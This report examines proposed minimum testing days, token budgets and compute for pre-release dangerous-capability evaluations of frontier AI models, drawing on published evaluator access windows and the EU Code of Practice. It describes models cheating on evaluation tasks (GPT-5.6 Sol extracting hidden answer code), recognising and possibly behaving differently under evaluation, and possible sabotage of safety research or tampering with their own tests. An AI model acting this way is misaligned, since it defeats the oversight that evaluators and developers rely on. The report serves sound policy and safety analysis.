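# Minimum testing days, compute and tokens for AI models before release

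## What is tested before release, and what a minimum would fix

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Before a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases one, its own staff, and often some outsiders, test the model for abilities that could help someone do serious harm. Researchers call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the large developers' industry body, lists the abilities developers usually look for: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating sophisticated cyberattacks, and carrying out AI research without human help. Outside testers have complained since 2025 that they get only days for this work. One answer is a rule that sets a minimum number of working days, amount of computation, or number of tokens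 (the units of text a model reads and writes) for testing.

Capture-the-flag hacking exercises are a clear example of how an evaluation works. The tester hides a piece of text, the "flag", in a small, isolated computer system. The model gets a command line and an instruction to find the flag. It looks for a weakness, tries to exploit it and submits what it finds, and a program checks the answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 71 such exercises that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave to ten models. Each model had five attempts at each exercise, and the score is the share of attempts that succeeded.

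AISI also builds cyber ranges, which simulate a whole company's network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest range so far, which has no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

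Developers use results like these when deciding whether to release a model. Several have published safety frameworks that name, in advance, capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. Evaluations test whether a new model has reached one of them. If it has, the developer may need to add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, and test again. Retesting also takes time, so a test that ends the day before launch can inform a public report but can hardly change the product.

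### Who does the testing

The developer's own team tests the model first. It has access during training, knows how the model was made and can test for as long as the company allows. But it works for the company that wants to release the model, so the Frontier Model Forum's report recommends some separation between the people who build a model and the people who assess it.

Private evaluators test models by agreement with the developer. METR, an American nonprofit, is best known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, while Apollo Research, based in London, concentrates on deceptive behaviour. Such groups bring specialist knowledge and may think of tests that the developer's staff had not. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes an imbalance of power between them and the companies, and possible conflicts of interest. *Expanding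 External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outsiders often have only "black-box" access, meaning they can send the model prompts and read its replies but cannot look at the computations inside it.

The UK government's institute, AISI, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology and the first state-backed body of its kind. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. An AISI post of October 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, names a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner, which may be CAISI under a new name. Both countries belong to an international network of ten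 members (nine states and the European Union) that publishes shared guidance on testing.

AISI has no legal power to compel access to a model and depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that in September 2026 the White House asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the request had been dropped by 12 October. A minimum number of testing days would do little for AISI if developers could refuse it access, so a minimum also needs a rule requiring access, or at least an established practice of granting it.

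### What a test consumes

A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. Every token a model reads or writes takes computation. The computation spent on using a finished model, rather than training it, is called inference compute, and it is a large part of a tester's costs.

A run is one attempt by a model at one task, from the first prompt until the model gives its final answer or the tester stops it. In a hacking exercise, the model types a command, reads the output and thinks about what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's new range took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429.

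A struggling model could keep going almost indefinitely, so testers set a token budget, the most tokens a model may use in one run. Published tests on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, typically allow about 64,000 tokens per run. The hacking exercises that McFadyen and colleagues analysed allowed 50 million, counting what the model read as well as what it wrote, and an earlier AISI range allowed 100 million.

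A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and the one that testers receive may differ from the one the public gets. AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to solve both of the cyber ranges AISI then had. Testing only the earlier one would have underrated the model. A longer test period does not remove this problem and may make it worse, since a developer that hands over a model a month before launch has a month to change it.

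Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the main methods. Testers rewrite the prompt, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, find ways around its safeguards, or build "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. Much of this is slow trial and error by skilled people.

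### Why a failed test proves little

When a model captures the flag, the tester knows that it can, but still needs to check how it did so. Models sometimes find answers left in the test environment, and in AISI's new range a misconfigured router gave both successful models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The tester can see how the model succeeded by reading the record of the run.

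Failure is harder to interpret, because a model may fail for reasons other than inability, such as the run ending too soon. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on the new range used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least half of its 12 successes into failures (provided that both figures count tokens in the same way). The report would then have been much more reassuring, even though the model was just as capable.

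The prompt may also have been poor, or the model may have refused to help. Scores alone don't distinguish refusal from inability, which is one reason AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off.

A tester may also miss a capability by making too few attempts, because models do not give the same answer every time. Suppose a model solves a task in one run out of ten, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. A tester who makes five independent runs has about a 59% chance (0.9^5) of seeing only failures and wrongly recording that the model cannot do the task. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

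Missing an ability for such reasons is usually called under-elicitation. It is a concern even when scores are high. AISI called its figures for the two Astra models "a conservative estimate", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and noted that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could all improve on them. Its earlier paper said the institute had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a system as a determined attacker would.

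More testing does not fix every weakness of a test. A model can behave differently when something in a prompt reveals that it is being tested, and *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says testers should look for this and report it. Results from a simulated network may also not apply well to real ones. The case for a minimum amount of testing is only that short runs, few runs and rushed elicitation all tend to make a model score below its real ability.

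### What a minimum would fix

A floor is a fixed minimum amount of testing required before release. It can be set in days, tokens per run, or total compute, and each of these controls something different.

More testing days mostly give people time to adapt tests to a new model, repair what breaks, read the records of failed runs and try better prompts. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. How much work gets done in that time depends on staffing. When Charnock and colleagues compare short and long test periods, they assume that the number of staff stays the same, so more days mean more expert hours. A minimum number of days does not guarantee that staffing stays the same or that the connection to the model works. The access window (the time between an evaluator's first access and the release)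 can be much longer than the number of days on which the evaluator could test at speed.

A minimum number of tokens per run would require testers to let a model continue to, say, 50 million tokens unless it solves the task or gives up earlier. This would address runs that end too soon, but it would not change the number of attempts or the quality of the prompt.

Total compute adds up all the runs in all the tests. For the capture-the-flag suite described above, 71 exercises with five runs each and up to 50 million tokens per run come to at most 17.75 billion tokens for one model. A minimum on the total alone would let the tester choose how to divide it. Fifty runs of 5 million tokens use as much as five runs of 50 million. The short runs are better at catching a success that is rare but quick, but only the long runs can show one that needs 30 million tokens.

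A rule can specify a number of days without setting a minimum. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to give the federal government voluntary access to their most advanced models "up to 30 days" before release. A company that hands over its model two days before launch would still meet that request. The EU's twenty days, by contrast, is a minimum.

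A stopping rule continues testing until more effort adds nothing to the results. To apply it, the tester plots the share of tasks solved against the tokens spent and looks for a plateau, where a larger budget adds almost no further success. If the curve is still rising when the money or time runs out, the test has measured only part of what the model can do. This rule addresses whether the testing was adequate much more directly than a fixed minimum does, but it is harder to plan for because nobody knows at the start how long the curve will keep rising. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that an apparent plateau can result from the test's own limits, such as a cap on the number of turns or a timeout.

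A vague duty sets a standard without a quantity. The EU Code gives a figure for days but otherwise calls for "appropriate" access, and AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, calls for "sufficient technical access". Such wording can let the requirement vary with the model, since a minor update may need little testing and a large jump in ability a great deal. But someone has to decide how much is sufficient, and if the rule doesn't say who, it is likely to be the developer, which has a launch date to meet.

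Compared with these alternatives, a minimum is attractive because almost anyone can check it. Two dates show whether an evaluator had twenty working days, and a usage log shows whether the runs reached 50 million tokens. Neither the checker nor the developer needs a theory of what the model might be able to do. But dates and logs record only the time and tokens used in testing, while the decision to release depends on the results, and above all on how far a model's failures show a real inability. Any minimum should therefore be judged by whether reaching it means that the testing was adequate.

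## How long evaluators have had with each model

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to a summary on Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) describes them as OpenAI staff or outside testers, who said they had "just days" to evaluate new models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had six months of testing, while testers of o3, which was about to launch, had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* puts some of the new test periods at less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with Meta, Google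 and xAI.

OpenAI also ran tests on checkpoints that it then kept developing, which a former technical employee called bad practice. It had promised specialised tests for misuse, such as training a model further on biological data to see how dangerous it could become, but according to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also said that no standard requires further training as part of a test. About a week later, a spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, that OpenAI's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair".

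In these accounts, the reply defends the quality of the testing but gives no number of days. The point about automation has some merit, because software can run a fixed set of tests far faster than people could in 2023. Automation helps less with elicitation, which still takes skilled people's time.

The comparison between six months and a few days is also imperfect, because six months is the length of a whole testing programme and "days" is the time particular testers had. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of published figures, quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (the report that a developer publishes with a model). OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but the card doesn't give the length of access for any of them. METR had at least 15 days to test o3 and the smaller o4-mini.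 Either other testers had much less time than METR, or "just days" meant something closer to two weeks.

### What the published documents record

Chen made the compilation with the help of an AI model, spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to consult the original sources. The entry for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, matches METR's own report. For Claude Opus 4.6, the dates and durations for AISI and Apollo Research match Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Chen wrongly credits one sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Stein et al."; it comes from Charnock and colleagues. The remaining entries are based on passages that Chen quotes from system cards and evaluators' reports.

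METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the clearest example of how much a single figure for testing time can leave out. METR accurately describes the evaluation as taking two weeks, but its results for the final version all date from the last week. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, on 14 November, and the final report came out on 19 November.

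The table therefore has separate columns for the access window, the time evaluators say they worked, and the version they tested. Two further sources fill gaps in it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about the access they give, and METR (2026) describes its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A dash means the source in the last column gives no figure.

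| Model and launch | Evaluator | Access window before launch | Time worked | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | Up to 9 days | 6 days | – | Chen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access | – | Earlier checkpoint | Chen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | Mostly one week | – | Chen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | – | Chen |
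| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Up to 28 days | Three weeks | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Chen; Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Less than a week | Early snapshot | Chen; Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 15 days, to METR's report | Two weeks | Early checkpoint, then the final one | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | At least 11 days | 8 days | – | Chen |
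| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI (US) | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming | – | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | Early snapshot | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI (US) | One week | – | – | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Up to 12 days | Shorter than the window | Early checkpoint, then a second one | Anthropic; Chen |
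| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | Chen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 (limited preview) | METR | – | – | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | METR |

Proposals for a minimum usually count business days, which would make several of these figures smaller. AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on a Thursday, so eight consecutive days would have included six weekdays. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested GPT-5.5 for eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026, which also included six weekdays. METR's six days with o1-preview included a weekend. The two figures for o3 may not conflict, because three working weeks contain 15 weekdays.

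GPT-5 is the only entry whose dates could add up to the EU Code's 20 business days. METR received the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, and the model launched 20 weekdays later, on 7 August. METR worked for about three of those four weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August. Chen notes that it is unclear whether METR's access continued until launch day. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had was more than two weeks and at most three, which suggests that METR's access ended before launch. In that case, no dated window in the table reaches 20 business days.

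The version tested matters as much as the dates. At least six of the fourteen entries involve an early or pre-release version, and in some of them the evaluator never reports on the released model. AISI later confirmed that its findings on Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to hold for the final model. Checking the final model is the right approach, but it takes more time, and a check made after launch can only correct the published findings.

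### What evaluators could not do in the time

Apollo Research's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of an evaluation running out of time. Apollo was testing for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It received an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. The model launched on 5 February. Chen adds that, by Apollo's account, it had less testing time than these dates suggest.

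In preliminary tests Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it seemed to be in an evaluation, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of alignment. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take a significant amount of time to develop. It therefore decided not to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one. The summary that Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's system card says not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

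How much of this was due to the short window is debatable. A model that recognises tests would have undermined Apollo's existing ones however long Apollo had. The short window mattered because the remedy was to design new tests. Apollo did not publish an estimate of how long that would take, so it is unclear whether 20 business days would have been enough.

AISI spent three working days testing whether the same model, Opus 4.6, would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it internally. It found no sabotage, and the model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for the two earlier models AISI compared. Apollo had seen Opus 4.6 do this often. The two groups used different scenarios and perhaps different checkpoints, either of which could explain the gap.

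The low figure is less comforting because Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests, even though it was less likely to mention them. When AISI asked whether a single interaction was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 correctly recognised evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

AISI acknowledged that it had tested a limited number of sabotage scenarios and no route to harm other than sabotage of safety research. It also warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident that it would not be caught. More days would probably have allowed AISI to test more scenarios and other kinds of harm, but would do much less to reveal sabotage that happens only when the model is confident it won't be caught.

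Other evaluators have also reported gaps in their testing. After six days with o1-preview, METR found that OpenAI's two o1 models did no better than the best public model it had tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A tester with more time might have been able to, though METR does not attribute the problem to time in its summary. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR did not manage a like-for-like comparison between its own scaffold and OpenAI's. It examined the model's written reasoning in only 81 runs and drew no confident conclusions from that small sample. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and called their findings preliminary and "a partial assessment", but they gave reasons other than time, such as testing methods that were still changing.

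The best evidence that a longer testing window helps comes from the evaluation of GPT-5. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said increased access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models". METR had worked with both levels of access. But Charnock and colleagues note that recent evaluations had not only lasted longer but also let evaluators read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, so we can't tell from GPT-5 which of the two changes made the difference.

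METR's main problem in testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was cheating, and extra days would have helped only if METR had spent them building tasks that are harder to cheat on. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR wanted to estimate the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that on scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

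Developers' own testers are also short of time. Anthropic discloses that its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". A misaligned model could in principle have tampered with its own tests. Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk, because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent aims in the model. But it warned that while development schedules stay compressed, staff may accept code changes they do not fully understand. A minimum that applied only to outside evaluators would not relieve that pressure.

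### Whether the windows are getting shorter

The table shows no simple trend. METR's working time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to 15 days or three weeks for o3 and three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That last drop may have been reasonable, because METR regarded the model as a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. METR's share of testing time seems to have grown during the same months in which the Financial Times' sources saw testing time fall sharply.

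AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Chen quotes Anthropic describing the Sonnet 4.5 arrangement as "fairly short notice". The three days for Opus 4.6 cover only AISI's misalignment tests, so they may not be comparable with the eight days for Opus 4.5, and three models are too few to show a trend.

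Before the period the table covers, outside testing lasted months. OpenAI gave outside testers access to versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before launch, and they continued testing until late June. Chen infers the two and a half months from the dates and does not know how long any one tester had. The work was also different, since the experts OpenAI recruited for GPT-4 probed the model and gave feedback, while METR in 2025 ran software agents through 170 tasks. If the two kinds of work are compared directly, the time available has fallen from months to weeks, but the published figures show no steady fall among evaluators who run agents through tasks.

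Most testing windows never become public, and those that do are not a random sample. Chen lists only models with a specific or approximate duration and warns that many others had outside testing of unknown length. The published windows could be skewed either short or long. Evaluators who had too little time have a reason to say so, as METR did when it wrote that it had conducted its o3 work "over only three weeks", while developers have more reason to advertise a long window than a short one. Developers also have some control over what evaluators publish. METR worked on both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the reports. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

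The Future of Life Institute's survey suggests that some evaluators elsewhere have had longer. Google DeepMind said its longest continuous access for an outside evaluator was more than three and up to five weeks, and xAI said more than five. Both answers describe the best case, not the usual one. Neither company named its evaluators to the institute, so outsiders can't ask them how many days they worked. The institute found no mention of outside evaluators' access for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. A broader review, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), concludes that evaluators have only rarely had access to a model more than a few weeks before its launch, which is more consistent with the table than with xAI's answer.

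The table also has fewer entries for 2026. It leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, but this does not mean that developers kept their testing windows secret. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic, dated 22 September 2026, so at least one outside group worked on that model.

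Newer launches also make it harder to say when a testing window ends. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI announced the model on 26 June 2026 and, at the US government's request, opened it first to a small group of trusted partners, with general availability planned for the following weeks. METR published its evaluation on the day of the announcement. Its window had closed if the window ends at the preview, but if it ends at general release, an evaluator would have had several more weeks in which the findings could still change what the public received.

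## The rules and proposals that name a number of days

The 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice are an example, and a developer could follow the Code with fewer. The White House's "up to 30 days" is a maximum. EU financial regulation sets a binding minimum of 12 weeks, but it applies to simulated hacking attacks on banks and similar firms.

### Which developers the EU Code covers

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, but it gives no number of days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in the detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues present it as a guide for demonstrating compliance with the Act, but acknowledge that following it is not conclusive evidence.

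Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but it can argue for its own way of doing so.

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties for such models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's safety rules, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to limit the duties to frontier models. The number of models covered affects how many days of testing a rule can require, because there are few qualified evaluators. They could perhaps spend a month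 on each of a dozen models a year, but not on each of several hundred.

### What the 20-day clause requires

Appendix 3.4 lists what a developer must provide to the teams that evaluate its model, including time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the evaluations, as appropriate for the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most of these risks and methods.

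Developers must give testers enough time, and 20 business days illustrates how much is usually enough. A developer that gave its testers 10 days would not automatically break the Code, but it would need a reason why its case differed from "most". The clause can also call for more than 20 days. Apollo Research concluded that it needed substantial new experiments to learn more about Claude Opus 4.6, and the testing period should be longer when the method is new and still has to be developed.

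Because the clause covers the developer's own testers as well as outside evaluators, it applies to the "time pressure" that Anthropic's staff described during the testing of Opus 4.6.

Charnock and colleagues read the clause more strictly. They write in one place that the Code considers 20 business days appropriate, and in another that it requires developers to provide them. They also treat 20 days as the minimum an outside evaluator should get under the Code, even for a minor update, though they concede that the Code is open to interpretation.

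The looser reading fits the wording better, because the same chapter sets firm deadlines elsewhere without introducing them as examples. A developer must finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, access to the framework within five business days.

Three of the Code's recitals, the paragraphs that guide its interpretation, affect how much freedom a developer has to choose the number of days. Under one, signatories are to read every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A company that allowed three days for a far more capable model and learned little would struggle to defend that choice. Another recital makes the amount of scrutiny proportionate to the risk, and a third supports considering alternative methods that achieve equal or better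 safety more efficiently. A company with highly automated tests could cite the second and third to justify a shorter period.

The chairs' statement mentions "difficult trade-offs" and feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, but neither it nor Appendix 3.4 explains why the figure is 20 working days. Without a stated reason, it is hard to tell which circumstances would justify a different number.

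### When the clock starts and stops

Appendix 3.4 does not specify when the 20 days begin. It treats access to the model as a separate item, and the work it lists under time includes designing the evaluations, which testers can partly do before they receive anything. A developer could therefore count weeks of preparation towards the 20 days. Charnock and colleagues read the 20 days as days of access, which is the more useful interpretation for an evaluator but not the only possible one.

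The clause also leaves open whether a new checkpoint restarts the period. For example, in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received checkpoints on 4 and 7 November 2025 and news of a possible bug on 12 November. If we count weekdays and ignore public holidays, a period of 20 business days would have ended on 1 December if it ran from the first checkpoint, 4 December if the second checkpoint restarted it, and 9 December if the bug did. METR published on 19 November, at least 12 calendar days before any of these dates.

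The 20-day periods for different risks can overlap. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A company with enough staff and compute can have separate teams work on all four in the same month. A small company with one evaluation team would need much longer.

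The end point is clearer, but it depends on release in the EU. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before "placing the model on the market", which under the AI Act means making it available in the EU for the first time. A launch limited to the United States would not trigger this requirement, and presumably neither would a preview limited to partners outside the EU. The Code might therefore not require the assessment until well after the first users had access to the model.

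If the assessment finds a risk unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It can reuse any part that is still appropriate, so the second round need not take another 20 days. But a developer that schedules exactly 20 days before its launch has no time to add safeguards and reassess.

During development, signatories also run lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, at points they choose in advance. The 20-day example does not apply to these evaluations because they do not have to meet the standards of Appendix 3.

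### Compute and staff

Appendix 3.4 also calls for "adequate compute budgets", which must allow sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeat runs, but does not specify a number of tokens or attempts. The developer must also provide adequate staffing and engineering support, including to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. When it hires outside evaluators, it may rely on their assurance that they have enough staff.

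Testers are also supposed to get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, information such as earlier test results. In principle, these provisions prevent most of the ways a month of testing can be wasted, but it is much easier to check the number of days than whether the compute budget is adequate.

The most demanding rule, in Appendix 3.2, contains no number. Testers must be at least as good at eliciting the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it in the scenario under study. They must also match the way the developer expects customers to use it, for example by giving it similar tools. For a cyberattack scenario, this could mean very long runs if a realistic attacker would pay for them, so a team could spend 20 business days on a model and still fall short.

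### When a developer can skip outside testers

Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators in addition to the developer's own. They need expertise in the risk, experience with evaluations and suitable information security, and must agree to protect confidential information they receive. The developer must give them the same access, time and other resources as it gives its own teams, and may not store or analyse what they type into the model, or its replies, without their permission.

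A developer does not need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier.

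This exception is sensible for a minor update, but it relies on a short test to decide whether the model needs a long one. If the short test fails to bring out the new model's full abilities, the developer may wrongly exempt it from the outside evaluation that could have found what the test missed. The Code partly guards against this by asking for a wide safety margin to cover measurement error. But it also accepts as a reference a model that was on the market before the chapter was published, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. That reference model may never have had 20 days of testing.

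The other exception is for a developer that cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. If testing starts only after the search ends, the two take eight working weeks. A company that wants a short gap between training and launch therefore has to find evaluators while it is still training the model.

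### Who checks, and what follows a breach

Signatories report their risk assessments to the AI Office, which checks whether companies relying on the Code comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code itself attaches no penalty to testing for less than 20 days. The Commission would have to show that the developer had breached the Act, for example because its evaluation fell short of the state of the art. The number of days would be evidence, probably strong if a signatory had promised adequate time and given its testers a weekend, and weak if it had allowed 17 days and could show that the results had stopped changing.

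Enforcement also needs people who can judge evaluations. The drafting chairs wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and proposed hiring methods like those of the UK's AISI. They worried that urgent deadlines left nobody at the AI Office free to follow frontier AI developments.

Draft EU rules would let the European Commission inspect a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the systems it runs on, with every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), commenting on the draft, welcomed this as a way to find risks that testing through an ordinary connection would miss, and to avoid long legal disputes over the Commission's powers. With this access, officials could repeat a doubtful evaluation themselves instead of arguing about whether it had lasted long enough, though probably only after release.

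### Charnock and colleagues' three levels

Charnock and colleagues try to define the Code's word "appropriate". They sort access into three levels, each combining a degree of model access, an amount of information and a length of time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and replies, with written reasoning, checkpoints and versions without safeguards | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
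| 2 | Also further training on the evaluator's data, and the probabilities the model gives to each token | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| 3 | Also the model's internal computations in full | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

The paper justifies the number by arguing that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones or re-run failed tests, and tend to find only obvious weaknesses. This reasonably summarizes evaluators' complaints but does not show that a fourth week solves the problem. The 20 days in the first two levels come from the Code itself, so the paper offers little independent support for the figure.

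It is also odd that levels 1 and 2 have the same 20-day minimum. Evaluators at level 2 have more to do, since they can train the model further and examine its token probabilities, and the paper notes that evaluators typically need more time to use deeper access. If 20 days is right for level 2, it may be more than a minor update needs. However, companies may mix levels under the proposal, giving more of one kind of access and less of another.

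Deeper access to a model can partly make up for a short testing period. For example, an evaluator who can see token probabilities needs fewer repeated samples to estimate how often the model will give a particular answer. But extra information is of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read it, and some hidden behaviours are very hard to find without seeing inside the model, however long the test lasts.

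Levels 1 and 2 are meant to describe what companies already do or have shown they can do. The authors believe level 2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. But they found no company that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days, and the windows they cite were far shorter, such as a week for Claude Sonnet 4. They worked from public information, so companies may have allowed more time without announcing it.

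### A standard written by evaluators

AEF-1, a standard from an association of testing groups called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets out "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), these include adequate access to the model, enough compute to explore and repeat tests, and enough time for a thorough assessment. Evaluators must also control the scope, methods and presentation of their work.

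*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce among the forum's founding members and reports that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. Evaluators wrote the standard, so it reflects experience of what testing requires, but they also have an interest in longer access. The AI Office's support could give AEF-1 more influence than a voluntary standard usually has, because a company seeking to satisfy the office would have reason to follow it.

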